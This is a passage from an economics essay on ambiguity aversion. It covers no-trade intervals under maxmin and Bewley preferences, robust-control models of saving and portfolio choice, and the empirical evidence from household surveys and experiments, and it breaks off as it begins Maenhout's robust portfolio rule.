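Risk aversion alone wouldn't keep the agent out of the market. For any smooth concave utility function $u$, a very small position changes utility by roughly $u'(W)$ times the change in wealth, so only the expected gain matters. An expected-utility agent therefore buys at least a little whenever the price is below the expected payoff, however much it dislikes risk.

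A maxmin agent evaluates purchases and short sales with different probabilities. At $x = 0$, the slope of its value $V$ is $u'(W)(1.6 - p)$ for purchases and $u'(W)(2.2 - p)$ for short sales, so the graph of $V$ has a kink there. Since $u'(W)$ is positive, zero is the best position whenever $1.6 < p < 2.2$. Agents with the same set of models therefore have the same no-trade interval, however risk averse they are. Risk aversion affects only how much they trade outside it.

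Billot, Mukerji and Tallon (2019), in *Market Allocations under Ambiguity*, describe the result as a first-order premium, meaning that the premium per unit does not vanish as the investment shrinks. An agent that knows that $q = 0.45$ and has a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.1 requires a discount of about 0.05 from the expected payoff of 1.9 to hold one unit, but only about 0.0005 per unit to hold a hundredth of a unit. The maxmin agent requires a discount of 0.3 per unit in both cases, even if it is risk-neutral.

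Whether a robust-control agent has this kink depends on which of Hansen and Sargent's versions it uses. A constraint agent fears models up to a fixed distance from its baseline, however small its position. Anthropelos and Schneider (2022), in *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity*, derive a formula for such agents, using a quadratic measure of distance in place of relative entropy. The agent values a plan at its expected utility under the baseline minus $\delta$ times the standard deviation of that utility, where $\delta$ grows with the distance allowed. Doubling a position doubles its standard deviation, so the penalty per unit stays the same. With a baseline of $q = 0.45$, the asset's mean is 1.9 and its standard deviation is almost exactly 1. Setting $\delta = 0.3$ gives the interval from 1.6 to 2.2 again.

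The multiplier version, which applied economists use most, penalizes a position roughly in proportion to its variance, which quadruples when the position doubles and becomes negligible for small positions. An agent with the same baseline, only cash to start with, and $\theta = 20$ buys about two units at a price of 1.8, sells about two units short at 2.0, and takes no position only at 1.9. This version therefore gives the agent a reason to trade less but not to stay out entirely.

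The no-trade interval has the same source as the taste for hedging. In *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) follow Dow and Werlang in using Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, a model closely related to maxmin in which the agent gives events weights that need not add up to one. They prove that the interval exists for every asset exactly when utility is concave and the weights of an event and its opposite never add up to more than one. In the example, the lowest probabilities of the two states are 0.3 and 0.4, and the missing 0.3 creates the interval.

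These conditions hold exactly when the agent likes perfect hedges and likes to diversify among assets that rise and fall together. Liking perfect hedges means that if a mixture of two assets pays the same in every state, the agent finds the mixture at least as good as the worse of the two. An agent with cash already has the constant payoff that a perfect hedge would provide, so it needs compensation to give that up.

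### When the agent already has something to hedge

Now suppose the agent also owns a claim that pays 1 in the high state and 3 in the low state. With $x$ units of the asset, it will receive $1 + 3x$ in the high state and $3 + x$ in the low state. Below one unit, it receives less in the high state, so its worst case is $q = 0.6$, under which each further unit is worth 2.2. Above one unit, it receives less in the low state, so its worst case is $q = 0.3$, and a further unit is worth only 1.6. At any price between 1.6 and 2.2, the agent therefore buys exactly one unit and receives 4 in both states. At a price of 2, this purchase raises its worst-case value, net of the price, from 1.8 to 2.

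The kink is now at one unit instead of zero, because it occurs where the agent's total wealth is the same in every state. Within the interval, the agent buys its one-unit hedge and then ignores price changes. Only an agent whose initial wealth is free of ambiguity stays out of the market.

Bewley's agents, by contrast, have incomplete preferences, so they cannot rank some pairs of options. They keep to the status quo unless a change is better under every distribution. At a price of 2, the expected gain from buying a unit is $2q - 1$, which ranges from $-0.4$ to $0.2$. Because the gain is positive under some distributions and negative under others, the agent doesn't buy, even when buying would remove all of its exposure. The expected gain from selling is $1 - 2q$, which can also be positive or negative, so the agent doesn't sell either.

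| Starting position, besides cash | Maxmin agent at a price of 2 | Bewley's agent at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| A claim paying 1 in the high state and 3 in the low | Buys one unit | Does nothing |
| One unit of the asset | Sells it | Does nothing |

Someone who inherits shares and leaves them untouched for years looks much more like Bewley's agent than Dow and Werlang's. Billot and colleagues make the related point that Bewley builds inertia into his model as the response to conflicting distributions, while maxmin theorists have to derive it from what the agent owns.

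A no-trade interval can also arise without ambiguity. Suppose an investor knows that both states are equally likely but, out of pessimism, gives the better outcome a weight of only 0.4. She values a purchase at $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$. When she sells short, the better outcome is owing 1, so she values what she will owe at $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$, and she does not trade at prices between 1.8 and 2.2. Economists call this rank-dependent utility, and it produces a kink at certainty.

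Mukerji and Tallon, in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, propose a way to tell the two apart. An observer offers the same person two assets with identical payoffs that depend on different events, for example draws from the known and the unknown urn. If her no-trade interval for one asset lies strictly inside her interval for the other, or is a single price inside it, some of the events must be ambiguous to her. The paper also argues that anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices will have a no-trade interval for bets on the unknown urn. *Comment on Ellsberg's two-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity* gives a counterexample to the proof and restores the result with modified axioms.

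### Prices without trades, and news without a response

If agents will hold the same position at many prices, more than one price may clear the market. Epstein and Wang showed this in 1994 for an economy with a representative investor. Suppose all investors start with only cash and share the set of models above, and one can buy the asset only if another sells it short. At any price from 1.6 to 2.2, they are all willing to take no position in the asset, so the price could jump from 1.7 to 2.1 without any news about the asset or any trade.

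This requires the economy to be exactly at the kink, with the same total wealth in every state. Billot and colleagues report that Rigotti and Shannon (2012) proved that such cases are exceptional. They also describe a reply by Mandler (2013), who argued that ambiguity-averse agents would invest in whatever technology evens out production across states, and so bring the economy to the kink. In his account, the agents' hedging makes asset prices volatile.

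Investors who own shares can also stop responding to prices. Illeditsch showed this in 2011 for risk-averse investors who receive news of uncertain reliability. After disappointing news, some holdings of risky shares hedge against misjudging how much the news matters, and investors keep them as prices move.

The investors in Condie, Ganguli and Illeditsch's *Information Inertia* (2015) ignore some of the news itself. They see a signal $s$, measured in standard deviations from its mean, that predicts an asset's payoff. They know only that its correlation $R$ with the payoff is between $R_a$ and $R_b$, both positive. Let $\bar d$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the payoff before the signal, and $\gamma$ the investor's risk aversion. After the signal, the gain from holding $x$ shares is worth

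$$x(\bar d - p) + xR\sigma s - \tfrac12 \gamma x^2 \sigma^2 (1 - R^2).$$

When the news is bad, $s$ is negative, and a higher $R$ has two opposite effects on someone who owns shares. It lowers the expected payoff, because the bad news counts for more, but it also lowers the remaining variance, because the signal has resolved more of it. The worst case balances the two at $R = -s/(\gamma x \sigma)$. If this value is in the investor's range, substituting it gives

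$$x(\bar d - p) - \tfrac12 \gamma x^2 \sigma^2 - \frac{s^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The signal now appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on $x$. The news makes the investor worse off but doesn't change how many shares they hold.

The investor ignores signals between $-R_b\lambda$ and $-R_a\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the Sharpe ratio, the asset's expected excess payoff divided by its standard deviation. If $\lambda = 0.4$ and the correlation lies between $R_a = 0.1$ and $R_b = 0.5$, the investor ignores mildly bad news, with signals between 0.04 and 0.2 standard deviations below the mean. Condie and colleagues set the range of correlations from a 99% confidence interval around a signal that explains 9% of the variance in returns, and find that investors ignore 16% of below-average signals at a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

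The investor holds a risky position throughout, so this inertia does not come from the kink at certainty. It depends on the maxmin rule. In the two other models of ambiguity aversion that Condie and colleagues try, investors always respond to news, though only a little if they are very averse to ambiguity. A few ambiguity-neutral investors are also enough to make the market price respond.

### Why cautious investors need not freeze a market

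An individual can avoid an asset only if somebody else holds it, so when all investors have doubts, the price must fall until they are willing to hold it. Suppose every investor owns one unit of the asset from the example and uses the maxmin rule. At a price of 2, they all want to sell and nobody wants to buy. The price falls to 1.6, where they are willing to keep what they have. Investors who were sure that $q = 0.45$ and indifferent to risk would pay 1.9, so doubt has lowered the price by 0.3 without changing what anyone owns.

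If some of those confident investors enter the market with plenty of cash, they will buy at any price below 1.9, so the maxmin investors sell them everything. This is close to a model by Easley and O'Hara (2009), in which ambiguity-averse investors end up with no risky assets and sophisticated investors hold them all. Reaching that outcome takes a lot of trading, and as Billot and colleagues point out, Easley and O'Hara distinguish staying out of an asset from a market freeze.

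When investors differ, doubt can even lead them to trade. Anthropelos and Schneider find that ambiguity-averse agents with similar beliefs do not trade assets that exist only as contracts between buyers and short sellers. But if agents differ enough in their attitude to ambiguity, both sides can gain from trade even if they agree on everything else, because those who like ambiguity will take the other side. In Mukerji, Özsöylev and Tallon's *Trading Ambiguity* (2023), investors differ in their aversion to ambiguity and assets differ in how ambiguous they are, and greater uncertainty goes with more trading as investors rebalance their portfolios. Trading freezes only if there is some further obstacle, such as the firm-specific ambiguity in the shopkeeper example.

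### Households and their portfolios

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016) ran the largest direct test of the link with share ownership, in *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*. In 2012 they gave Ellsberg's two-urn choice to 3,258 members of a representative US internet panel, with a prize of 15 dollars. The survey adjusted the known odds until each respondent was roughly indifferent between the two urns. A respondent who was indifferent when the known urn offered a 40% chance of winning had an ambiguity aversion of 10 points, the shortfall from 50%. By their first choices, 52% of respondents were ambiguity-averse, 10% neutral and 38% ambiguity-seeking.

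Dimmock and colleagues then compared these answers with what people owned, controlling for wealth, income, education, risk aversion, trust and financial literacy.

| Outcome | Average | Change with one standard deviation more ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares (2,943 people) | 23% | 2.0 points lower |
| Owns shares, among those with at least 500 dollars in financial assets (1,881 people) | 37.3% | 3.7 points lower |
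| Part of financial assets in shares, among shareholders (731 people) | 51.4% | 4.0 points lower |

The direction fits Dow and Werlang's argument. The effect on ownership seems modest, since one standard deviation is about 21 points on the scale, although Dimmock and colleagues point out that it matches the effect of a $238,000 difference in wealth. These survey answers are also noisy. On one of two check questions, 30% of respondents contradicted their earlier choices. Among those who passed both checks, the estimated effect on ownership was larger, at 2.5 points.

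Ambiguity-averse respondents were also less likely to own foreign shares and more likely to own shares in their employer. A purely risk-averse person should avoid their employer's shares, because they would lose both their job and their savings if the firm failed. This pattern is therefore better evidence of ambiguity aversion than low share ownership is.

None of this shows a kink, because the survey records whether people own shares at the prices they faced, while a no-trade interval describes what they would do at other prices. A multiplier agent who wants only a small holding may also stay out because opening an account isn't worth the trouble. This alternative looks weaker among people with some money to invest, where the effect is larger. Both kinds of rule predict the lower share of wealth in equities among people who do own them.

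A sample of Dutch households gives less support. Billot and colleagues report that Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker found a relation between ambiguity aversion and share ownership only among people who saw share returns as highly ambiguous, not in the sample as a whole.

The financial crisis of 2008–2009 allows a rough comparison of maxmin with Bewley's theory. Among US respondents who had owned shares before the crisis, the more ambiguity-averse were more likely to sell. A maxmin owner sells when a wider set of models lowers the worst-case value below the price, whereas a wider set gives Bewley's agent even less reason to trade. But only about 7% of these owners sold, and the survey measured their ambiguity aversion about three years later.

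Bianchi and Tallon (2017), in *Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices*, used monthly account records from 2002 to 2011 for 511 clients of a French financial institution. They measured the clients' ambiguity aversion with questions about hypothetical lotteries. The more ambiguity-averse clients kept a steadier fraction of their money in risky funds. Bianchi and Tallon see this as consistent with models of portfolio inertia, but these clients kept the fraction steady by trading. If a client has 50 in shares and 50 in bonds and the shares rise by 20%, doing nothing leaves about 55% of the portfolio in shares, and she must sell shares worth 5 to get back to half. An agent inside a no-trade interval would let the fraction drift. The records therefore suggest that ambiguity-averse people manage their exposure actively, which fits hedging better than inertia. Because every client already held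 one of these investment contracts, the data can't show who stays out of the market.

Inactivity alone is poor evidence of ambiguity aversion. In *Inertia of Institutional Investors*, Irani and Kim (2019) examined over 39 million observations and found that professional investors do not trade about one in five of their stocks for at least three months. Trading costs explained only part of this, and the inactive investors did worse afterwards. Irani and Kim suspect a behavioural bias.

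### Looking for the kink in the laboratory

Experimenters can test this directly because they can vary prices. Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv (2014) gave subjects a budget to divide among three securities, each paying out on one colour of ball drawn from an urn. Subjects knew the probability of one colour but not how the remaining probability was split between the other two. A subject who holds equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities gets a payoff that doesn't depend on the unknown split, so equal holdings are the laboratory counterpart of starting with cash. A subject with kinked preferences should keep the amounts equal over a range of prices, while one with smooth preferences should buy more of the cheaper security as soon as the prices differ. According to Billot and colleagues, some subjects did hold equal amounts at different prices, but others behaved more like expected-utility or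 smooth ambiguity-averse agents.

Bossaerts, Ghirardato, Guarnaschelli and Zame (2010) had subjects trade ambiguous securities. The ambiguity-averse subjects ended up holding none of them but affected their prices, because the others had to hold the whole supply. Both results fit a market in which people differ in their attitudes to ambiguity and some have kinked preferences.

Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji designed an experiment to distinguish kinked preferences from smooth ones. They compared a family of rules, including maxmin, that mix the worst case with the best case against a smooth model that averages over the possible distributions with extra weight on the bad ones. The ambiguity-averse subjects' choices were closer to the smooth model. If most ambiguity-averse households resemble these subjects, distrust alone would only shrink their shareholdings, and something else, such as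 the cost and effort of investing at all, would have to explain why so many hold no shares.

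## Saving more because future income may be worse than the model says

A household that distrusts the forecast of its wages can't reduce its exposure as an investor can by selling shares, because it can't sell its future wages and no insurer will guarantee them. It can, however, consume less and save more. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) finds that a consumer who fears that future income will be worse than the model predicts saves more, even when ordinary risk has no effect on saving. This result is the best reason to expect agents that distrust their models to accumulate resources, because the consumer's total stock of resources grows rather than just moving into safer forms.

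Their model includes habits and physical capital. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* works through a smaller version that one can nearly solve by hand.

### A consumer who trusts his income model

The consumer gets utility $-(c_t - b)^2$ from consuming $c_t$ in period $t$. The number $b$ is a satiation level, beyond which more consumption would make him worse off. He discounts the future by $\beta = 0.95$ a period. His income has a permanent part $z_1$ and a transitory part $z_2$:

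$$y_t = z_{1,t} + z_{2,t}, \qquad z_{1,t+1} = z_{1,t} + 0.15\, w_{1,t+1}, \qquad z_{2,t+1} = 0.30\, w_{2,t+1} .$$

The shocks $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A promotion changes the permanent part of his income, while a bonus raises the transitory part for one period. Whatever he doesn't spend earns a gross return $R$, so his assets follow $a_{t+1} = R(a_t + y_t - c_t)$. I set $R = 1/0.95 \approx 1.053$ so that $\beta R = 1$. Interest then exactly offsets impatience, and he has no reason to shift consumption towards the present or the future.

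If he trusts this model, his best plan is to spend all of his permanent income and a twentieth of everything else:

$$c_t = 0.05\, a_t + z_{1,t} + 0.05\, z_{2,t} .$$

He can spend a twentieth of a windfall every period without running it down. Under this plan he expects next period's consumption to equal today's. The variance of changes in consumption is $\alpha^2 = 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 \times 0.30^2 = 0.022725$, and 99% of that comes from the permanent shocks.

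The consumer's spending rule does not depend on the size of the shocks, so he does no precautionary saving. If income became twice as volatile, he would be worse off but would spend the same amount.

Suppose that a consumer's satiation level is $b = 3$ and he has a permanent income of 2, no assets and no transitory income. He consumes 2, which is 1 short of satiation.

### Adding an adversary

Now suppose the consumer fears his income model is wrong. As in the multiplier version of robust control, Nature can shift the mean of each shock, at a penalty of $\theta$ times the square of the shift. With $\sigma = -0.05$, the penalty rate is $\theta = -1/\sigma = 20$. A shift of one unit moves income by one standard deviation of the shock, so Nature can lower income by more at the same penalty when income is noisier. The volatility of income therefore now affects the consumer's choices.

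Luo and Young (2014), in *Induced Uncertainty, Market Price of Risk, and the Dynamics of Consumption and Wealth*, give a formula for his spending. In the notation used here, it becomes

$$b - c_t = \frac{b - c_t^{\text{trust}}}{1 - \Pi}, \qquad \Pi = \frac{\beta\,|\sigma|\,\alpha^2}{(1-\beta)^2},$$

where $c_t^{\text{trust}}$ is what a trusting consumer would spend with the same assets and income. The numbers above give $\Pi \approx 0.43$, so the robust consumer stays 1.76 times as far below satiation. He consumes 1.24 and saves 0.76.

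This amount follows from the worst-case model, in which the mean of the shocks falls by about 0.27 standard deviations, almost entirely in the permanent part, so his permanent income drops by 0.04 a period. The 0.76 he saves grows to 0.80 with interest, which pays for 0.04 of extra consumption in every later period. That is just enough to keep his consumption steady if the worst case comes true. If the baseline model is right, his consumption will rise.

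### Why ordinary risk has no such effect

The value of an extra unit of savings depends on marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of consumption. For this consumer it is $2(b - c)$, a straight line in consumption $c$. If $b = 3$ and he will consume either 1 or 3 next period with equal odds, his marginal utility will be either 4 or 0. The average is 2, the same as if he consumed 2 for certain, so the risk gives him no reason to save more.

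With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is $1/c$, which is convex, so it rises more when consumption falls than it drops when consumption grows by the same amount. An even chance of consuming 1 or 3 gives an average marginal utility of $\tfrac12(1 + \tfrac13) \approx 0.67$, against 0.5 for a certain 2. Savings are therefore worth more when the future is risky, which is the usual source of precautionary saving.

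A consumer who distrusts his model can save more even when his marginal utility is linear, as it is with quadratic utility. If nature raises the probability of consuming 1 from 50% to 60%, his average marginal utility rises from 2 to 2.4. He saves because he plans for a lower average income. As QuantEcon explains, he solves the same planning problem as a consumer who trusts the model, but uses a more pessimistic forecast.

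### More saving, or less patience?

The theorem in the 1999 paper describes a consumer whose fear that his model is wrong makes him save more, and whose discount factor must fall to offset that extra saving. Summaries of the paper often report that a concern for robustness is equivalent to a lower discount factor. Since a lower discount factor means less patience, this wrongly suggests that fear makes people spend more.

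Start with a trusting consumer for whom $\beta R = 1$. The theorem gives the discount factor that a robust consumer needs in order to choose exactly the same plan:

$$\hat\beta(\sigma) = \beta + \frac{\sigma \alpha^2 \beta}{1 - \beta} .$$

Since $\sigma$ is negative, $\hat\beta$ is below $\beta$. For $\sigma = -0.05$ it is about 0.928. This consumer's fear makes him want to save more, but his impatience exactly offsets that. In his worst-case model, the gap between $b$ and his consumption grows by a factor of $\beta/\hat\beta \approx 1.023$ each period, so a gap of 1 becomes 1.26 after ten periods. Under the baseline model, he expects it to stay at 1.

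A second theorem keeps the robust consumer's patience at $\beta R = 1$ and looks for a trusting consumer who would imitate him. This one must be more patient, with a discount factor of

$$\tilde\beta = \frac{\beta(1+\beta)}{2(1+\sigma\tilde\alpha^2)}\left[1 + \sqrt{1 - \frac{4\beta(1+\sigma\tilde\alpha^2)}{(1+\beta)^2}}\,\right].$$

Here $\tilde\alpha^2$ is the variance of changes in the robust consumer's own consumption. His spending responds 1.76 times as strongly to news about his resources, so this variance is about $1.76^2 \times 0.022725 \approx 0.070$, which gives $\tilde\beta \approx 0.990$. (QuantEcon's chart of the formula uses the trusting consumer's 0.022725 instead. That gives 0.967, which understates how much the robust consumer saves.)

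| Consumer | $\sigma$ | Discount factor | Expected change in the gap, baseline model | Expected change in the gap, worst-case model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0 | 0.950 | None | Not applicable |
| Robust, with patience lowered to imitate him | −0.05 | 0.928 | None | Grows 2.3% a period |
| Robust, with unchanged patience | −0.05 | 0.950 | Shrinks 4.0% a period | None |
| Trusting, with patience raised to imitate the robust consumer | 0 | 0.990 | Shrinks 4.0% a period | Not applicable |

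A robust consumer therefore does not always build up wealth. At this interest rate and level of fear, he does so only if his discount factor is above 0.928. Below that, he is impatient enough to run his wealth down, though fear makes him do it more slowly.

QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* describes an economy of consumers who differ in how much they distrust their income models, and gives each the discount factor from the first theorem. Solving each type's problem separately produces the same spending rule to eleven decimal places. Changing a robust type's discount factor by 1% moves the rule by 0.26 or more. The more distrustful consumers are less patient, but they own neither more nor less than the others, whereas in most models with one interest rate the most patient people end up with all the wealth. In a simulation of 20,000 consumers, the correlation between distrust and final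 consumption was −0.0002.

In the same lecture, the only asset is a loan from one person to another, so market clearing requires total net savings to be zero, and society as a whole cannot accumulate. If everyone had $\beta = 0.95$ and a milder fear ($\sigma = -0.02$), they would all want to lend at the old interest rate of 5.3%. By the first theorem, the rate would have to fall to about 4.0% before they were content to save nothing on average. An economy that can build machines or lend abroad can accumulate the extra savings.

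### What American data can show

Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999) estimated their full model on quarterly US consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996. They couldn't estimate from these data how much the consumer fears that the model is wrong, because every pair of $\sigma$ and $\hat\beta$ from the first theorem predicts the same consumption and investment. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, describe this as a ridge in the likelihood function, along which all pairs fit equally well. The 1999 paper therefore estimated the other parameters as if the consumer had no such fear, and used asset prices to choose among the pairs.

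Asset prices can help because the robust consumer values payoffs using his worst-case model. He demands more compensation for holding an asset that does badly when his income falls. Economists measure this compensation by the market price of risk, the highest extra return available per unit of standard deviation. If the worst-case model shifts the mean of the shocks by 0.27 standard deviations, the market price of risk rises by about 0.27. Standard consumption-based models predict too low a market price of risk, so adding fear of misspecification helps bring the prediction closer to the data.

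This is indirect evidence that people fear their models are wrong, and even more indirect evidence that they save more because of it. Consumers who trust their models but dislike variable utility enough would produce the same prices. American saving is equally consistent with people who distrust their models and with people who trust them but are slightly more patient. The case that distrust increases saving therefore rests on theory and on the assumption that people who distrust their models are otherwise about as patient as those who don't.

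### Slow declines and the breakdown point

If the trusting consumer's income in the example drops by 1 for a single period, he borrows or draws on savings and reduces his consumption by only 0.05. A permanent drop of 1 reduces his consumption by 1 in every period. Nature faces the same penalty for distorting either kind of shock, so it concentrates almost entirely on the permanent one.

Splitting the movements of marginal utility into slow and fast waves shows the same pattern. With $\sigma = -0.05$ and future movements discounted, the worst-case model for the consumer with the lower discount factor has 3.2 times the power of the baseline at the slowest frequency and about 1% less than the baseline at the fastest.

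Slow declines are also hard to rule out with data. In QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, which reproduces the 1999 estimates, shocks to the persistent part of US income eventually fade by only 0.2% a quarter. At that rate a shock takes almost 90 years to lose half its size, but the data cover only 27 years, so it is hard to tell a shock that fades this slowly from one that never fades.

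Fear has a mathematical limit in this model. As $\theta$ falls, Nature distorts the model more. At

$$\underline\sigma = -\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{\alpha^2} \approx -0.110,$$

the gap that the imitating consumer fears grows as fast as the interest rate, 5.3% a period. Beyond this breakdown point, Nature can inflict harm that grows faster than discounting and the penalty can contain. Every plan then has a worst-case value of minus infinity, so the theory can't recommend one. The same limit applies to the robust consumer who keeps his discount factor of 0.95. More volatile income brings it closer: doubling the standard deviations of both shocks moves the breakdown point to about −0.028.

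The advice becomes strange well before the breakdown point. At $\sigma \approx -0.077$, the consumer with an income of 2 saves all of it, and with more fear he plans negative consumption, which quadratic utility allows. Economists usually use past data to keep the fear milder than this, but the breakdown point is still useful because it shows that unlimited fear doesn't produce a policy in this framework.

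### Does the stock grow without limit?

In the example, the consumer needs 20 in assets to consume 3 in every period, because a twentieth of 20 supplies the missing unit. Let $D_t$ be the extra assets he needs to stay at satiation forever. A trusting consumer falls short of $b$ by $0.05\,D_t$, and the robust consumer falls short by $0.05\,D_t/(1-\Pi) \approx 0.088\,D_t$. Since he invests what he doesn't consume, the budget equation gives

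$$E_t D_{t+1} = R\left(D_t - (b - c_t)\right) \approx 1.053 \times (1 - 0.088)\, D_t \approx 0.96\, D_t .$$

Under the baseline model, the gap between the distrustful consumer's assets and their long-run level of 20 shrinks by 4% a period, and so does the gap between his consumption and its long-run level. He adds 0.8 to his assets in the first period. After 14 periods, he expects to consume more than the trusting consumer, who still consumes 2. After 17 periods, he expects to have about 10 in assets.

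So the fear makes him accumulate, but only towards a fixed level of total resources. Financial assets alone have no fixed ceiling, because a permanent pay cut raises the amount he needs to reach satiation. He may also take a very long time to get near the target. With QuantEcon's calibration to the 1999 estimates, the gap between his resources and the target shrinks by only 0.24% a quarter, so it takes about 72 years to halve. Over a working life, he would look much like someone who accumulates without end.

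The ceiling comes more from quadratic utility than from distrust. At the satiation point $b$, marginal utility is zero, so lowering the consumer's income would do no harm at the margin, and Nature stops distorting the model. Above $b$, Nature raises his income in the formulas, because more consumption would now lower his utility. Luo and Young avoid this by considering only consumption below $b$.

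They also report some discouraging evidence. Quarterly US data from 1947 to 2014 reject the restrictions that the standard model, without fear, places on how income growth and the saving rate move together. They then estimated their own consumption equation, which includes fear and limited attention, and the result was explosive. Consumption moved ever further from where it started instead of levelling off, as it should for a consumer approaching a ceiling.

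With exponential utility, $-e^{-\gamma c}$, there is no satiation level, and more consumption always helps. Luo and Young note that ordinary precaution then adds a constant amount to saving, however rich the consumer is. One can add distrust by letting Nature lower the mean of his shocks by up to $\bar v$ standard deviations each period, a limit that doesn't depend on his wealth. Nature always uses the whole allowance, and the condition for optimal saving gives

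$$E_t c_{t+1} - c_t = \frac{\log(\beta R)}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma \alpha^2}{2} + \bar v\, \alpha .$$

The terms on the right are the effects of patience, ordinary risk and distrust, and none depends on wealth. If $\beta R = 1$, the total is positive, so consumption and assets grow by a constant amount per period forever. With $\bar v = 0.27$, distrust contributes 0.04 a period, and with $\gamma = 1$, ordinary risk contributes another 0.01. But if the discount factor is below about 0.90, the patience term outweighs the other two, and the consumer runs his assets down forever.

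This version limits Nature's distortion directly because the multiplier version does not work here. Exponential utility falls so steeply at low consumption that, with normally distributed income, Nature can drive the value of any plan to minus infinity for any finite $\theta$.

Even a consumer who trusts his model accumulates wealth forever if he has exponential utility and $\beta R = 1$, though more slowly than one who distrusts it. Distrust widens the range of discount factors for which wealth grows without limit. With utility such as the logarithm, where a loss of fixed size matters less to the rich, an impatient consumer should stop accumulating at some finite level of wealth, because he worries less about his wages as they become a small part of his resources.

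All of these calculations assume that savings earn a known return.

### Consumers who don't watch their income closely

So far the consumer has known his permanent income exactly. Luo and Young study one who can only process a limited amount of information, an idea that economists call rational inattention. Each period he receives a noisy signal about his permanent income and moves his estimate part of the way towards it. Let $g$ be the part that he moves. The surprises in his estimate then have a variance that is

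$$\frac{g}{1 - (1-g)R^2}$$

times the variance of the true shocks, and $\Pi$ rises in the same proportion.

Suppose $g = 0.5$, which corresponds to half a bit of information per period. The ratio is 1.12, so $\Pi$ rises from 0.43 to 0.48. If the consumer in the example believes that his permanent income is 2, he now saves 0.94 instead of 0.76. He fears that he will spend freely because he thinks he is well off, and then learn that he never was. A quadratic consumer who trusts his model doesn't react to this noise, because $\Pi$ is zero for him however much he can observe. Limited attention raises saving here only because it adds to the uncertainty that a consumer who distrusts his model fears.

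Luo and Young find an opposing effect when the consumer also doubts his way of estimating income. This doubt leads him to give new signals more weight. In one of their examples, where he can process 0.6 bits per period, stronger doubt raises this weight, $g$, from 58.3% to 60.2%. He then tracks his income more closely and faces smaller surprises, so he has less reason to save. In the cases they plot, the direct effect of fear is larger, and saving still rises overall.

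Hansen, Sargent and Wang had earlier looked for a similar interaction, using a consumer who sees his total income but not its permanent and transitory parts. They expected this to raise the market price of risk considerably, but they found little additional effect after adjusting $\theta$ to keep the worst-case model equally hard to detect. Their result on prices doesn't conflict with Luo and Young's formula, which concerns saving at a given $\theta$. Together, the two results suggest that some of the effect of inattention depends on holding $\theta$ fixed.

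### Doubt about the average and doubt about the spread

So far, nature could change only the mean of income, and this restriction affects the result. The smooth model of ambiguity aversion from the previous section shows why.

In a two-period version, the agent considers several models of next period's income and gives model $i$ a weight $p_i$. Let $U_i(s)$ be its expected utility next period under model $i$ if it saves $s$. The agent values its future at

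$$V(s) = \phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_i p_i\, \phi(U_i(s))\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing, concave function. A straight line for $\phi$ gives ordinary expected utility, and more curvature means more aversion to ambiguity. The benefit of saving a little more is

$$V'(s) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, \phi'(U_i)}{\phi'(V)} \times \sum_i \hat p_i\, U_i'(s), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{p_i\, \phi'(U_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, \phi'(U_j)} .$$

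An ambiguity-neutral agent would use $\sum_i p_i\, U_i'(s)$ instead. Ambiguity aversion therefore raises the benefit of saving if two conditions hold.

The fraction in front is at least 1 if the agent's absolute aversion to ambiguity, $-\phi''/\phi'$, doesn't increase as the agent becomes better off. Saving improves the agent's prospects under every model, and if this also makes the agent less averse to ambiguity, saving has an additional benefit. Economists call an agent ambiguity-prudent if ambiguity leads it to save more, and they associate this with decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion. When $\phi$ is exponential, which corresponds to the multiplier rule, the fraction is exactly 1 and saving doesn't have this additional benefit.

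The other condition concerns the weights $\hat p_i$, which are tilted toward models with low expected utility. The tilt raises the benefit of saving if extra money is worth more under those models. This is always true when the models differ only in how much they lower income, because with concave utility, extra money is worth more to someone who has less.

Ambiguity aversion may not increase saving when the models differ in risk. Suppose the consumer with $b = 3$ doesn't know which of two jobs he will have. One lets him consume 1.8 for certain, and the other gives him 1 or 3 with equal odds. The risky job has the lower expected utility, −2 against −1.44, so ambiguity aversion increases its weight. But his expected marginal utility is 2 in the risky job, compared with 2.4 in the safe one, because the risky job pays more on average. If $\phi$ is exponential, ambiguity aversion therefore makes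 him save less.

With logarithmic utility, the risky job is again the worse one, but it now also has the higher expected marginal utility, 0.67 against 0.56, so the same doubt makes him save more. When people doubt how risky their income is, the effect on saving therefore again depends on whether marginal utility is convex. Doubt about the average level of income raises saving with any concave utility function, provided that aversion to ambiguity doesn't grow as people become better off.

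## Holding safe and liquid assets

The consumer in the previous section doubted his wages but not the return on his savings. An investor who doubts the returns can keep the same amount of savings but move it into assets she trusts, such as cash or short-term government bonds. This is probably what most people mean when they say that frightened investors run for safety. The move does not by itself determine whether she also ends up with more wealth.

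### Maenhout's rule

Robert Merton showed in 1969 how an investor who trusts her model should divide her wealth between a risky asset and a safe one. *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing* (Maenhout, 2004) extends his analysis to an investor who fears her model is wrong.

Let $r$ be the safe return, $m$ the risky asset's expected return in excess of $r$, $\sigma$ its volatility, and $w$ the share of wealth in it. If the investor's relative risk aversion $\gamma$ doesn't depend on her wealth, she values a portfolio at its expected return minus a charge for variance, $r + wm - \tfrac12\gamma w^2\sigma^2$. Now let Nature lower the expected return by $u$ standard deviations, at a penalty:

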